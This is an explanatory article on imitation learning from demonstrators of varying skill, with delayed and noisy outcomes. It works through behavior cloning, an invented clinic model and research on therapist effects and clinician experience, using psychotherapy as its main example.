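# Imitation learning from demonstrators of widely varying skill, with delayed and noisy outcomes

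## What does it mean to learn from people of unequal skill?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from records of how others acted. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, trains a model to predict what the people in the records did. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, traces the method to studies from the 1960s and to ALVINN, a self-driving vehicle from 1988. The method is still widely used. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundational technique for large-scale robot control, and developers of language models apply the same procedure to text and call it supervised fine-tuning.

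Much of the research assumes that the demonstrators are good at the task, but often they are not, or not equally. Suppose a company trains a model on transcripts from hundreds of psychotherapists. Some of them help their patients more than others do, but nobody knows which. The only evidence is one questionnaire score per patient, which arrives months later and depends mostly on things outside the therapist's control, such as how ill the patient was at the start or whether she found a job in the meantime. It is not obvious whether the model would end up better than, worse than, or about as good as the average therapist in the transcripts.

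Companies already train models on material of this kind. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model behind Slingshot AI's chatbot Ash was trained on data that included over 100,000 hours of transcripts. Clinicians then helped fine-tune it. Slingshot AI's *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* describes a last phase that adjusts the model to immediate and longer-term signals from its conversations with users. In June, the online therapy provider Talkspace (2026) announced a fine-tuned language model called Tee. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Talkspace has 6,000 licensed professionals on its platform and built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes. Neither company said in its launch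 announcement whether it knew how the patients of individual therapists had fared.

### One exchange and the terms for it

A patient being treated for depression tells her therapist at her fourth session that she did not do the exercise they had agreed on, because there was no point. He could reassure her that everyone misses a week, explain again why the exercise matters, or ask what went through her mind when she sat down to do it.

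The therapist here is the demonstrator, the person whose recorded behavior a model learns to copy. The situation (most papers call it the state, s) is all the information he has when he answers: the patient's last remark, the sessions before it, and the intake form. His reply is the action, a. A policy, π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, so that π(a | s) might be 0.6 for the reassurance and 0.1 for the question. Therapists have policies in this sense, even if none of them could write down the numbers, and so do language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the response as the action. The model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before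 it.

The outcome is the measured result of a case, such as how far the patient's symptom score has fallen by the end of treatment. A reward is the number that a learning algorithm maximizes. An engineer can use the outcome as the reward, or can use something else, such as a clinician's rating of each reply or the output of a reward model, a second model trained to score behavior.

### What behavior cloning optimizes

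Behavior cloning looks for the policy under which the recorded actions are most probable. With N recorded pairs of situation and action, it maximizes

(1/N) · Σₖ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives this formula with a minus sign, as a loss to minimize, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the same loss to define supervised fine-tuning as behavior cloning. In practice, a program goes through the transcripts, computes the probability that the current model assigns to each reply the therapist made, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise that probability.

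The formula does not include outcomes, so shuffling the outcome scores among the patients, or deleting them, would not change the trained model.

Suppose that in 100 recorded moments like the one above, the therapists reassured 60 times, explained 30 times and asked 10 times. The cloning objective is average log-probability, and the policy that maximizes it reproduces those shares (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), scoring −0.90 with natural logarithms. Suppose also that asking helps patients most. Patients would then do better with a policy that asks 90 percent of the time and splits the remainder evenly between the other two responses, but that policy scores much lower, at −2.71.

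The usual vocabulary makes differences in skill easy to miss. Zeng and colleagues write of an "expert policy" and treat each recorded response as a "golden answer", which is reasonable if a developer commissioned the responses from experts. In a clinic's archive, however, the "expert" is whichever clinician saw the patient, skilled or not. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) are more careful in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They let the demonstrator follow any policy, optimal or not, and give the learner records without rewards. Their theory bounds the gap J(demonstrator) − J(model), where J is the expected total reward under a policy. By that standard, a model succeeds if it closely matches its demonstrator, even a mediocre one.

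Records can also differ even when they are equally good. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes diverse demonstrations, which come from people who act differently but equally well, from diverse-quality demonstrations, which mix experts and amateurs. Therapy records are likely to be diverse in both senses. A cognitive behavioral therapist, who works on a patient's present thoughts and habits, and a psychodynamic therapist, who looks for older and less conscious conflicts, might answer the patient above quite differently and get the same results. So an unusual reply doesn't by itself show that a therapist is skilled or unskilled.

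### Why psychotherapy is the test case

Therapists work largely by talking, so a transcript captures much of what they do. Chen (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, used language models to score therapists' empathy and exploration in about 2,000 hours of transcripts, after checking the method against human annotations. Both behaviors had small but consistent associations, turn by turn, with how much clients disclosed and how much emotion they expressed. What clients disclose or express within a session is little evidence of whether they recovered, but the study shows that researchers can measure what therapists do at scale.

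Clinics measure recovery with short questionnaires. A common one for depression is the PHQ-9, which has nine items and is scored from 0 to 27. A score of 10 or more suggests moderate or severe depression. Hull and colleagues gave it to users of Ash at the start and after two, four, six and ten weeks. Researchers have also compared the results of human therapists for decades, so there are measurements of how much those results differ.

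Learned policies are easier to test in robotics, where much imitation research takes place. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot demonstrations, too, may contain errors and varying operator styles, and recommends running the learned policy through the whole task and watching the result. This often takes a few minutes, and anyone can see whether the cup is on the shelf, whereas the equivalent test for a therapy model is a clinical trial.

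Outcomes in teaching, medicine and financial advice are delayed and noisy, as they are in therapy. A teacher's pupils sit an exam at the end of the year, and their marks depend heavily on what they knew at the start. A physician's choice of drug may affect whether a patient is admitted to hospital years later. A financial adviser's clients learn after a decade whether the plan worked, and by then the market has affected the result more than the adviser has. Each profession has large archives of what both good and poor practitioners did.

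### The example clinic

An invented clinic will put numbers on the problem. It has 100 therapists with 40 patients each, 4,000 patients in all. Outcomes are on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and higher is better. The outcome of patient j with therapist i is

yᵢⱼ = uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ is the therapist's skill, meaning how far above or below the clinic average that therapist's patients would end up over an unlimited caseload. The term eᵢⱼ covers everything else, such as the severity of the illness, events in the patient's life and errors in the questionnaire. The variance of u is ρ = 0.05 and the variance of e is 0.95, so ρ is the share of total variance due to therapists, called the therapist effect. Its value here is within the range that studies of real therapists report. Both u and e are normally distributed, and they are independent of each other. Patients come to therapists at random,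 so no therapist has a systematically harder caseload. In real clinics some do, which makes skill harder to judge from outcomes.

The standard deviation of skill is then √0.05, or about 0.22. If one standard deviation of outcome equals 6 points on the PHQ-9, patients of a therapist one standard deviation above average in skill would score about 1.3 points lower than patients of an average therapist. The best of the 100 therapists would be about 0.56 standard deviations of outcome above the clinic mean, and the best ten would average about 0.39 above it. These therapists would be good ones for a model to copy, but they are hard to identify, and single cases help little. If we compare one patient of a therapist who is one standard deviation above average in skill with one patient of a therapist who is one standard deviation below, the better therapist's patient has the better outcome only 63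 percent of the time.

Skill can be defined by results or by comparison with an optimal policy. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, defining a demonstrator's expertise as the probability that any given action in that person's records came from the optimal policy. This is convenient in simulated tasks, where researchers can train a near-optimal policy and compare the demonstrator's actions with it. In therapy, nobody can write down the optimal reply to the patient who skipped her exercise, so results are the only standard.

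The calculations also assume that a model that copies a therapist's recorded behavior acquires that therapist's skill. If it imitates a therapist with u = 0.3, its patients end up 0.3 above the clinic average. This assumption is optimistic, because a transcript leaves out tone and posture, some of a therapist's success may come from being a person, and the copy will have flaws.

Theory is fairly encouraging about the flaws. Foster and colleagues proved that when a demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of recorded cases a model needs does not have to grow with the length of each case. The proof assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range, and that the set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's and does not itself grow. Under these conditions, a long treatment would be no harder to copy than a short one. But real therapists are less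 consistent than that, and experimental results are more mixed. On two simulated robot tasks, Park and Levine found that policies that chose one movement at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh demonstrations, while policies that committed to 25 movements at once did far better. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in conversation. The assumption is still useful because it separates the question of whom to copy from how well copying works. Where it fails, the gains calculated for the clinic will probably be too high.

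### Noise and delay

The outcome score is a poor guide to skill partly because it is noisy and partly because it is delayed, and these problems need different remedies. Noise is the part of the score that is due to chance, and averaging over more patients reduces it. The chance component of one patient's score has a standard deviation of 0.97, which falls to 0.15 in the average over a therapist's 40 patients. Waiting does not reduce noise, because the part of a score that is due to chance stays the same over time.

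Delay means that the score comes long after the action, and adding more patients does not shorten the wait. If treatment lasts six months, a clinic that tries a new way of answering patients has to wait six months for the first final scores, whether it includes 40 people or 4,000. Delay and noise can occur separately. The result of a multiple-choice exam that comes back a year later is late but exact, while a patient's rating of a session on the way out is prompt but noisy.

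In an archive of finished cases, the outcomes are already recorded, and the example clinic has all 4,000 scores. The delay still makes it hard to attribute an outcome to particular actions. If a treatment runs to 12 sessions and the therapist speaks 50 times in each, one score covers 600 actions, and nobody can tell from that score whether the question in session four helped. Delay also tends to add noise, because more of the patient's life happens between the therapist's reply and the questionnaire. Some patients drop out and never fill in the final questionnaire.

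### Four ways to respond

A developer with such an archive can clone everyone, training on all 4,000 cases alike and accepting their mix of skill. Another option is to infer skill, by estimating from the recorded behavior itself which therapists are better and copying those more. A third option is to filter or weight by outcome, so that the model copies only the cases that ended well, or copies them more strongly than the rest. A fourth is to learn a value or a reward, by training a model to predict how good an action is in a given situation and then searching for a policy whose actions it predicts to be good.

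Cloning everyone and inferring skill from behavior don't use the outcome scores, so noise and delay in the scores cannot affect them. Filtering, weighting and learning values from outcomes rely on those scores for all their extra information, so their possible gain depends on how much of the variation in the scores is due to the therapists.

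## How much do therapists differ, and can the better ones be identified?

The example clinic has a therapist effect of 5 percent by definition. In real clinics, researchers have to estimate the effect from patients' scores, and their estimates range from 0 to 55 percent. The average is close to 5 percent, though several recent studies of online treatment found effects on depression below 2 percent.

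### Estimating a therapist effect

Each therapist treats many patients, so patients are "nested" within therapists. The therapist effect measures how much more alike outcomes are for patients of the same therapist than for patients of different therapists. It would be zero if it made no difference who the therapist was.

Researchers usually estimate it with a multilevel model. Like the formula for the example clinic, the model splits each patient's outcome into a part due to the therapist and a part due to everything else. It then estimates the variance of both parts, σ²ₜ for therapists and σ²ₑ for patients, and the therapist effect is

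ρ = σ²ₜ / (σ²ₜ + σ²ₑ)

Johns, Barkham and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review of therapist effects*, define the effect by this ratio, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation.

In *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (2016), Saxon, Firth and Barkham applied the method to 4,034 patients with symptoms of depression and their 61 therapists in an English public service. The outcome was the fall in a patient's PHQ-9 score between the first and last session. After adjusting for differences between patients, such as starting severity, anxiety and unemployment, they estimated a variance of 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between patients of the same therapist. The therapist effect was 2.117 / (2.117 + 34.641), or 5.8 percent.

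The standard deviation between therapists was √2.117, or about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9, and the average patient improved by only 6.8 points. The variance figure sounds small partly because variance is in squared units.

If 45 percent of patients in the example clinic do well enough to count as recovered, then 54 percent would recover with a therapist one standard deviation above average in skill, and 36 percent with a therapist one standard deviation below. If each therapist treated 40 patients, about 22 of the first therapist's patients would recover and about 14 of the second's. For therapists two standard deviations above and below average, the rates would be 63 and 28 percent.

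### Why the best and worst groups look further apart than they are

Saxon and colleagues also grouped their therapists, classing one as above or below average only if the 95 percent confidence interval around that therapist's deviation from the average excluded zero. They counted a patient as recovered if the PHQ-9 score fell by more than measurement error could explain and ended below 10.

| Therapists | Number of therapists | Patients | Average fall in PHQ-9 | Average recovery rate |
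|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 10 | 543 | 4.2 points | 25.6% |
| Average | 43 | 2,958 | 6.8 points | 46.4% |
| Above average | 8 | 533 | 9.9 points | 63.7% |

These figures exaggerate the differences in skill, because the same patients were used both to group the therapists and to measure each group. Some therapists reached the top group partly because they happened to get patients who would have done well anyway. That luck raises the group's average, but it would not carry over to the therapists' next 60 patients.

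The model's variance estimate gives a rough idea of the exaggeration. If therapists' true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.46 points, the best 8 of 61 average about 2.4 points above the mean and the worst 10 about 2.2 points below it. Even perfect selection would then produce a gap of about 4.6 points, but the table shows 5.7. Selection was imperfect because it relied on about 66 noisy scores per therapist, so the true gap between the chosen groups is probably nearer 4.1 points. This corresponds to recovery rates of very roughly 59 and 32 percent, instead of 64 and 26. The averages in the table also seem to be raw scores, so case mix may account for part of the difference. A fairer comparison would use half of each therapist's patients to pick the groups and the other half to measure them.

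### Estimates from other clinics

Baldwin and Imel (2013) reviewed 46 studies with 1,218 therapists and 14,519 patients. According to a summary by Johns and colleagues, the average therapist effect was 5 percent, with about 3 percent in clinical trials and 7 percent in routine practice. Johns and colleagues then reviewed 20 studies from 2012 to 2016 and also found a weighted average of 5 percent, with a range from 0.2 to 29 percent. In these studies, the average was higher in trials (8.2 percent) than in routine practice (5 percent), but only three of the studies were trials.

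Much of that range is probably noise. *Reliability of Therapist Effects in Practice-Based Psychotherapy Research* (Schiefele, Lutz and colleagues, 2016) reports that 43 of Baldwin and Imel's 46 studies had serious sample-size problems. The studies had a median of 9 therapists and 7.6 patients per therapist. If the true effect is 5 percent, an estimate from a study of that size has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a result of 0 or 14 percent would be unsurprising. In the example clinic, with 100 therapists and 40 patients each, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

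Schiefele and colleagues combined eight datasets from the United States, Britain and Germany, covering 48,648 patients and 1,800 therapists, to find out how large a study should be. They drew samples of different sizes from the combined data and estimated the therapist effect in each. Johns and colleagues report that Schiefele's team recommended 1,200 patients, which a study can reach with different combinations of therapists and caseloads.

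Some recent studies pass that threshold and report much smaller effects. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 8,145 clients of 44 therapists at an Australian online clinic. Therapists accounted for 1.4 percent of the variance in how depression changed over time, and 0.7 percent of the variance in whether it improved by a clinically significant amount. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention for adults* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) found that therapists accounted for between 0.2 and 0.7 percent of the variance in symptom change in three German trials.

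Therapists in these programs had little room to differ. The Australian clients worked through five standard lessons online, and an earlier study at the clinic found that therapists spent an average of 111 minutes on each client. In the German trials, therapists sent written feedback that they adapted from prepared blocks of text.

Therapists at a Danish service met clients by video and chose their own methods, yet they also differed little in their results. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting* (Opsahl, Meinert and Brødsgaard, 2026) reports therapist effects of 0.015 for depression, 0.029 for anxiety and 0.000 for stress, from 1,221 clients and 91 therapists. So standard materials can't be the whole explanation for small therapist effects. Treatment averaged only 4.7 sessions, which may have left little time for differences to build up. The estimates are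 also weaker than one would expect from the sample size, because only 23 percent of clients who attended a session had scores from both the start and the end.

Mehta, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression*, compared two therapies within one Dutch trial. Therapists accounted for 10 to 16 percent of outcome variance in a flexible psychodynamic therapy and 2 to 6 percent in a structured cognitive behavioral therapy. The difference was statistically significant for only one of three outcome measures, and the therapists had treated about four patients each, so the exact figures are unreliable. The direction is plausible, though, because therapists who follow the same script have less room to differ in skill. If the difference is real, an archive of brief, structured online treatment would be easy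 to collect but might contain few differences in skill for a model to learn from.

### Are therapist effects an artifact?

Some researchers doubt that therapist effects are as large or as common as the averages suggest. Their best-known example is a large American trial of treatments for depression, in which 17 therapists treated between 4 and 11 patients each. Schiefele and colleagues recount that one team found no variance due to therapists, while another found about 8 percent in the same data. Anderson, Ogles and colleagues (2009), in *Therapist Effects*, attribute the disagreement partly to how the teams estimated their models and treated outliers. The 8 percent estimate is weak evidence that the therapists differed in skill, because it depends on such choices.

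Small studies can also overestimate, on average, how much therapists differ. A variance cannot be negative, so when therapists do not differ, an estimate can be too high but never too low. Therapists also see different kinds of patients. If one therapist works in a poor district and another near a university, each one's patients will resemble one another for reasons unrelated to therapy. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only if the clinic recorded them, and the service that Saxon and colleagues studied made no formal diagnoses.

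Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*, offer a partial reply. They started with a trial inside an English service and widened the data in steps until they included the service's whole routine dataset. Therapist effects were not statistically significant in the trial but became significant as the data grew to include more therapists and patients. A small trial can therefore miss differences that exist in the surrounding service. But routine data also bring back the uneven assignment of patients to therapists, so the result doesn't answer the objection about case mix.

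Services that assign patients by availability offer better evidence on that point. At the Australian clinic, administrative staff assigned clients based on therapists' capacity, and Feliciano and colleagues still found statistically significant therapist effects on every outcome they examined. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* (Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues, 2024) studied 68 therapists and 5,582 clients at a Dutch institution that also assigned clients by availability. The therapist effect on symptom change was 2.6 percent, or 2.1 percent after adjustment for client characteristics.

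The effect seems to be real, but under the fairest assignment it was less than half the usual 5 percent. It is hard to tell whether the lower figures are due to the assignment or to the treatments, which were brief in both places. For the example clinic, 5 percent remains a reasonable main assumption, and 1 percent is a useful pessimistic one.

### How many patients it takes to rate a therapist

A clinic can be sure that its therapists differ and still be unable to tell which of them are better. A therapist's average over n patients has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/n, where ρ comes from skill and the rest from chance. The share that comes from skill is the reliability of the average:

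reliability = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 patients per therapist, as in the example clinic, this gives 0.68 if the therapist effect is 5 percent and 0.29 if it is 1 percent. The table also includes the Danish figure for depression and a figure typical of the highest estimates for flexible therapy.

| Therapist effect (ρ) | Reliability with 10 patients | Reliability with 40 patients | Patients needed for 0.8 |
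|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 396 |
| 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 263 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 76 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 36 |

A therapist who finishes treatment with 40 patients a year would need almost two years to reach a reliability of 0.8 at ρ = 0.05, and almost ten years at ρ = 0.01, by which time their skill may have changed.

Suppose the clinic picks two of its therapists at random and guesses that the one with the better average is more skilled. The guess is right 81 percent of the time at ρ = 0.05 and 68 percent at ρ = 0.01, compared with 50 percent by chance.

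Reliability also determines how far to trust an unusually good record. If a therapist's 40 patients average 0.40 above the clinic mean, the best estimate of that therapist's skill is the observed average multiplied by the reliability. This gives 0.27 at ρ = 0.05 and 0.12 at ρ = 0.01, and the rest of the 0.40 is most likely luck.

A sample can therefore be large enough to measure the therapist effect but too small to rate individuals. Schiefele and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 100 therapists with 10 patients each. That may be adequate for estimating ρ, but at ρ = 0.05 each therapist's average would have a reliability of 0.34. Even in the English service, where therapists had an average of 66 patients each, Saxon and colleagues could not distinguish 43 of the 61 therapists from the average. A clinic can often use its records to identify therapists at the extremes, but not to rank all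 of them.

### Is skill one thing?

The example clinic gives each therapist a single number, u, that is the same for all patients and all parts of the job. Real therapists may be better with some patients than with others, or better at some parts of the job.

Therapists seem to differ more in their effects when patients are more severely ill. The earliest study, by Ricks in 1974, compared two therapists who treated disturbed adolescents. Of one therapist's 15 patients, 4 developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the other's 13. Johns and colleagues note that the two therapists appeared to act differently mainly with the more disturbed patients. Two therapists are far too few to generalize from, but Johns and colleagues also concluded from their review that therapist effects appear related to severity. The effect was smallest in university counseling centers, at 2.4 percent.

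Differences between therapists also grow with the length of treatment. Saxon and colleagues estimated a therapist effect of 2 percent for patients who attended two sessions and around 40 percent for those who attended 20, though few patients stayed that long. Patients who stay for 20 sessions differ from those who leave after two, which may explain part of the increase. But if the increase is real, long cases are more informative about skill than short ones.

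The choice of outcome can change which therapists look skilled. Janse and colleagues compared therapists on symptom change, dropout, referrals elsewhere, number of sessions and client satisfaction. Therapists' results on one measure only weakly predicted their results on another, with no correlation above 0.32 in absolute value. Noise explains some of this, because two unreliable averages will correlate weakly even if they reflect the same skill. Still, a developer who selects therapists by client satisfaction may not be selecting the ones whose patients recover.

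Therapists may also be better at one kind of therapy than another. In *Are Some Therapists More Effective When They Deliver One Type of Therapy* (2026), Coyne, Constantino and colleagues pooled data on 492 patients and 30 therapists from five trials. The trials randomly assigned patients with depression to cognitive behavioral or psychodynamic therapy, and the same therapists delivered both. On average, the therapies did equally well, but 14 of the therapists (47 percent) had results that differed between the two therapies by at least 0.2 standard deviations. The largest difference was 0.65.

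The evidence that therapists vary in this way is stronger than the evidence about any one therapist. With about eight patients per therapist in each therapy, the raw difference between a therapist's two averages has a standard error of about half a standard deviation. The statistical model helps by pulling these noisy differences toward the average, but it can't supply the information that more patients would provide.

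For a model that learns from an archive, the best therapist to copy may therefore depend on the patient and the method. Estimating this would require splitting each therapist's caseload into smaller groups, which would make each estimate less reliable. If a therapist's 40 patients divide evenly between two kinds of therapy, each average is based on 20 patients and has a reliability of 0.51 at ρ = 0.05.

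### What better therapists do, and whether a transcript shows it

A model can copy only what the records contain, so it matters whether better therapists say different things. The best predictor of effectiveness identified in the review *Healing in a Social Context* is how therapists respond in interpersonally difficult moments. According to the review, effective therapists do not differ from less effective ones in age, gender, experience, profession or theoretical orientation, or in how they rate their own social skills.

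Anderson and colleagues developed a test of this. Actors re-enacted eight short scenes from real therapy, with patients who were angry, withdrawn, overly compliant or controlling. One patient insists the therapist can't help him. At set points the therapist being tested answers aloud, as if the patient were in the room, and a recorder captures the first, unrehearsed reply. Two clinicians then rate the replies for qualities such as warmth, empathy, persuasiveness and the ability to give hope.

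Twenty-five therapists at a university counseling center, who had treated 1,141 clients between them, took the test. Clients of the higher-scoring therapists improved faster. When the analysis also included age and self-reported social skills, only the test score accounted for differences between therapists. But the sample was small, and the main analysis left out one therapist with exceptionally poor results. About 77 percent of the outcome data came from before the test, so perhaps earlier success with clients had made some therapists more confident and fluent when they took it.

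In an earlier experiment, which Anderson and colleagues describe, the same group selected doctoral students with high or low interpersonal skills, some from psychology and others from fields such as history and biology, then had them see clients for seven sessions. Clients of the high scorers did better at the end and three months later. This design avoids the problem of timing, so it gives better evidence that the skill comes before the results.

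Difficult moments may not be essential to the test. Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Trait Empathy and State‐Level Emotion*, gave both difficult and easy scenes to 96 people interested in becoming therapists and found that skill ratings on the two were highly correlated. If the same is true of practicing therapists, ordinary stretches of a transcript would also provide evidence of skill.

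Some of the skill shows in writing. *Automatic rating of therapist facilitative interpersonal skills in text* describes a version of the test in which therapists reply to eight text messages and trained observers rate the replies. The scale keeps empathy, warmth, persuasiveness and the ability to repair a strained relationship. It replaces verbal fluency and emotional expression, which depend partly on the voice, with emotional engagement and sensitivity to the medium. A model trained on transcripts could in principle learn the skills that observers can rate from text.

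Other ratings of therapists' behavior have been less informative. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* rated how closely therapists adhered to the methods of cognitive behavioral therapy and how competently they applied them. Competence did not predict patients' outcomes, and adherence had only a negligible association with them. An expert's rating of a session may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring the patient's outcome.

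Better therapists also keep more of their patients. In the English service, 26.5 percent of patients seeing above-average therapists left treatment early, compared with 33.9 percent of those seeing below-average therapists. Among patients who completed treatment, scores fell by 11.3 points with above-average therapists and 5.6 with below-average ones. Among those who dropped out, the falls were 3.2 and 2.3 points. Saxon and colleagues cite research linking dropout to how well therapists build and repair the relationship with a patient. A transcript may contain the remark that persuaded a discouraged patient to come back, but the only evidence that it worked is that another session took place.

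## Do clinicians improve with experience, and if not, why?

On average, therapists do not get better results as they gain experience, at least over the periods researchers have tracked. Several studies find a slight decline.

### Following the same therapists over time

Most of the older research compared senior therapists with junior ones at a single point in time. A meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert (1995) found a modest advantage for more experienced therapists, but most later comparisons found none. These comparisons are hard to interpret because senior and junior therapists also differ in age, training and workload. A better design is to follow each therapist for years and compare their later patients with their earlier ones.

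Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues (2016), in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?*, were the first to do this on a large scale. They used 18 years of records from a large American university's counseling center, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of 4.73 years of data per therapist. Before every session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. Staff assigned patients mainly according to which therapists were available, so senior therapists did not systematically get the hardest cases.

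The researchers took each patient's fall in score between the first and last session and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores. The average was 0.94, similar to results in clinical trials. They then fitted a multilevel model that gives each therapist a starting level and a yearly trend:

outcome = therapist's starting level + therapist's trend × years + chance

The average trend was −0.012 a year (95 percent confidence interval −0.021 to −0.004). The researchers calculated that this equals one fewer successful outcome per 148 patients with each additional year. The decline remained after they adjusted for the patient's initial severity, the length of treatment, and the therapist's age, earlier experience and caseload.

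The lack of improvement is better established than the decline. Trainees at the center received one to three hours of supervision a week, and some stayed on as licensed staff, so losing that support may have lowered their results. Therapists also saw their later patients in later calendar years, and none of the reported checks separated the effect of experience from that of calendar year. The study could also have missed an early period of rapid learning, because the average therapist had started graduate school about five years before seeing their first patient in the data.

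When Goldberg and colleagues fitted a separate line to each therapist's results, 67 of the 170 lines (39 percent) sloped upward. Many of those upward slopes could be due to chance. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, and with so few, nearly half of all the lines would slope upward by chance even if no therapist changed. The multilevel model accounts for chance, and its estimates imply that therapists' true trends have a standard deviation of about 0.017 a year. If the trends are normally distributed, about 24 percent of therapists were improving, and even a therapist two standard deviations above the average trend gained only 0.02 a year.

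Therapists did get slightly better at keeping patients past the second session. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2 percent for each year of the therapist's experience, or about 17 percent over ten years.

Later studies broadly agree that therapists' outcomes don't improve with experience. *Does practice really make perfect?* (Germer, Weyrich et al., 2022) repeated the analysis with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients at a German university clinic. It found essentially no association between experience and symptom change, remission or early termination, though there were tentative signs that experienced therapists needed fewer sessions to get the same result. *Exploring therapist effectiveness across multiple domains over time* (Coleman, Porter et al., 2024) used data from 613 therapists and 42,690 clients over about 12 years. It found that results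 worsened slightly for general distress, anxiety and life functioning. Harder cases don't seem to explain this, because the therapists' clients became less severely ill over time.

The results for online treatment are similar. In one German trial with 21 therapists, Heinrich and colleagues found that clients improved by 0.58 fewer PHQ-9 points for every 100 clients their therapist had already treated. In another trial, with 10 therapists, they found no trend.

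The evidence on dropout is less consistent. *What therapist experience, a nickel, and cup of coffee have in common* (Miller, 2024) describes a study by Bugatti and colleagues of more than 2,500 practitioners, which found that client dropout rates rose with practitioners' time in practice. The small gain at the American center may therefore not hold elsewhere.

One recent study does find a benefit. According to the psychologist Daryl Chow, Zumbul and Kivlighan (2026) followed 45 closely supervised trainees and 192 clients, in treatments that averaged 60 sessions. More experience, measured in hours of client contact, was associated with lower client distress, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But the benefit did not carry over to clients a trainee saw later, so the trainees may have been learning how to help a particular person. The result may also partly reflect ordinary recovery, since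 a therapist's hours accumulate while the client is in treatment.

### Physicians and surgeons

Experience doesn't reliably improve physicians' work. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005) reviewed 62 studies of how quality of care varies with physicians' years in practice. Physicians with more years in practice did worse on every measure in 32 studies and better on every measure in only one. Most of the studies measured knowledge or adherence to guidelines, and few measured patients' health.

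Tsugawa and colleagues (2017) found that 10.8 percent of older Americans admitted to hospital died within 30 days if their physician was under 40, compared with 12.1 percent if the physician was 60 or over. Among physicians who treated many patients, age made no difference. The same group found that surgeons' patients tended to die slightly less often if the surgeon was older. These comparisons can't separate experience from the period in which a doctor trained. But surgeons see many of their mistakes within hours or days, so they have a better chance than most clinicians of learning from them.

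### Settings where therapists improved

Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues (2016) found that outcomes improved at a counseling agency in Calgary, Canada, that was deliberately trying to improve them. Across 153 therapists over seven years, the agency's outcomes rose by 0.035 standard deviations a year. Individual therapists' own outcomes rose by nearly as much, so hiring better therapists or losing weaker ones did not seem to explain the gain.

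Both the Calgary agency and the American university center collected outcome scores. Therapists at the university could use the scores as they saw fit, while supervisors in Calgary routinely reviewed them with therapists, as three of the researchers explain in the Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?* Every two weeks, Calgary staff could also meet an outside consultant to discuss clients who were not improving and choose skills to work on. This is a form of deliberate practice, or repeated work on a specific weakness, outside normal performance, with a coach and immediate feedback. The agency had no comparison group, so other changes over the seven years may have contributed.

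*Transforming the effectiveness and equity of a psychological therapy service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) describes a similar effort at an English service whose recovery rates had fallen below the national standard. Managers first introduced weekly supervision based on outcome scores. Eighteen months later, therapists began meeting in small groups to practice individual skills. Among the 35 practitioners who stayed throughout, the share of patients with a reliable improvement in depression rose from just under 50 percent to 55 percent after the first change and 56 percent after the second. The therapist effect fell from 4.9 to 1.8 percent, mostly after the second change.

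The results are less impressive for the service as a whole. The average fall in PHQ-9 score across all its practitioners was 5.9 points before the changes and 6.0 afterward. The service had also drawn attention because its results were poor, and poor results tend to improve somewhat on their own.

Randomized trials provide stronger evidence about feedback, though on a narrower question. *Patient-focused research* (Lambert, Hansen and Finch, 2001) describes a method that draws typical recovery curves from data on over 10,000 patients, compares each new patient's scores with the relevant curve, and alerts the therapist if the patient is falling behind. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* counts more than 40 randomized trials of feedback systems. The largest meta-analysis covered in the 2024 review *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment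 Outcomes* combined 58 studies and found that feedback reduced dropout and improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.17 for patients who were off track.

These trials mostly show that an alert helps the patient it concerns. The therapist may or may not treat later patients any better. If feedback raises every patient's outcome by 0.15 from a therapist's first day, therapists who have always had it will show no upward trend. That would reconcile the trials with the results at the American center, where therapists could always see scores in real time but did not improve on average.

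### Why experience teaches so little

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for much of their careers about expert intuition, with Kahneman studying its errors and Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can acquire reliable intuitions if their environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and they have a long opportunity to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, unlike long-term political forecasting, which meets neither.

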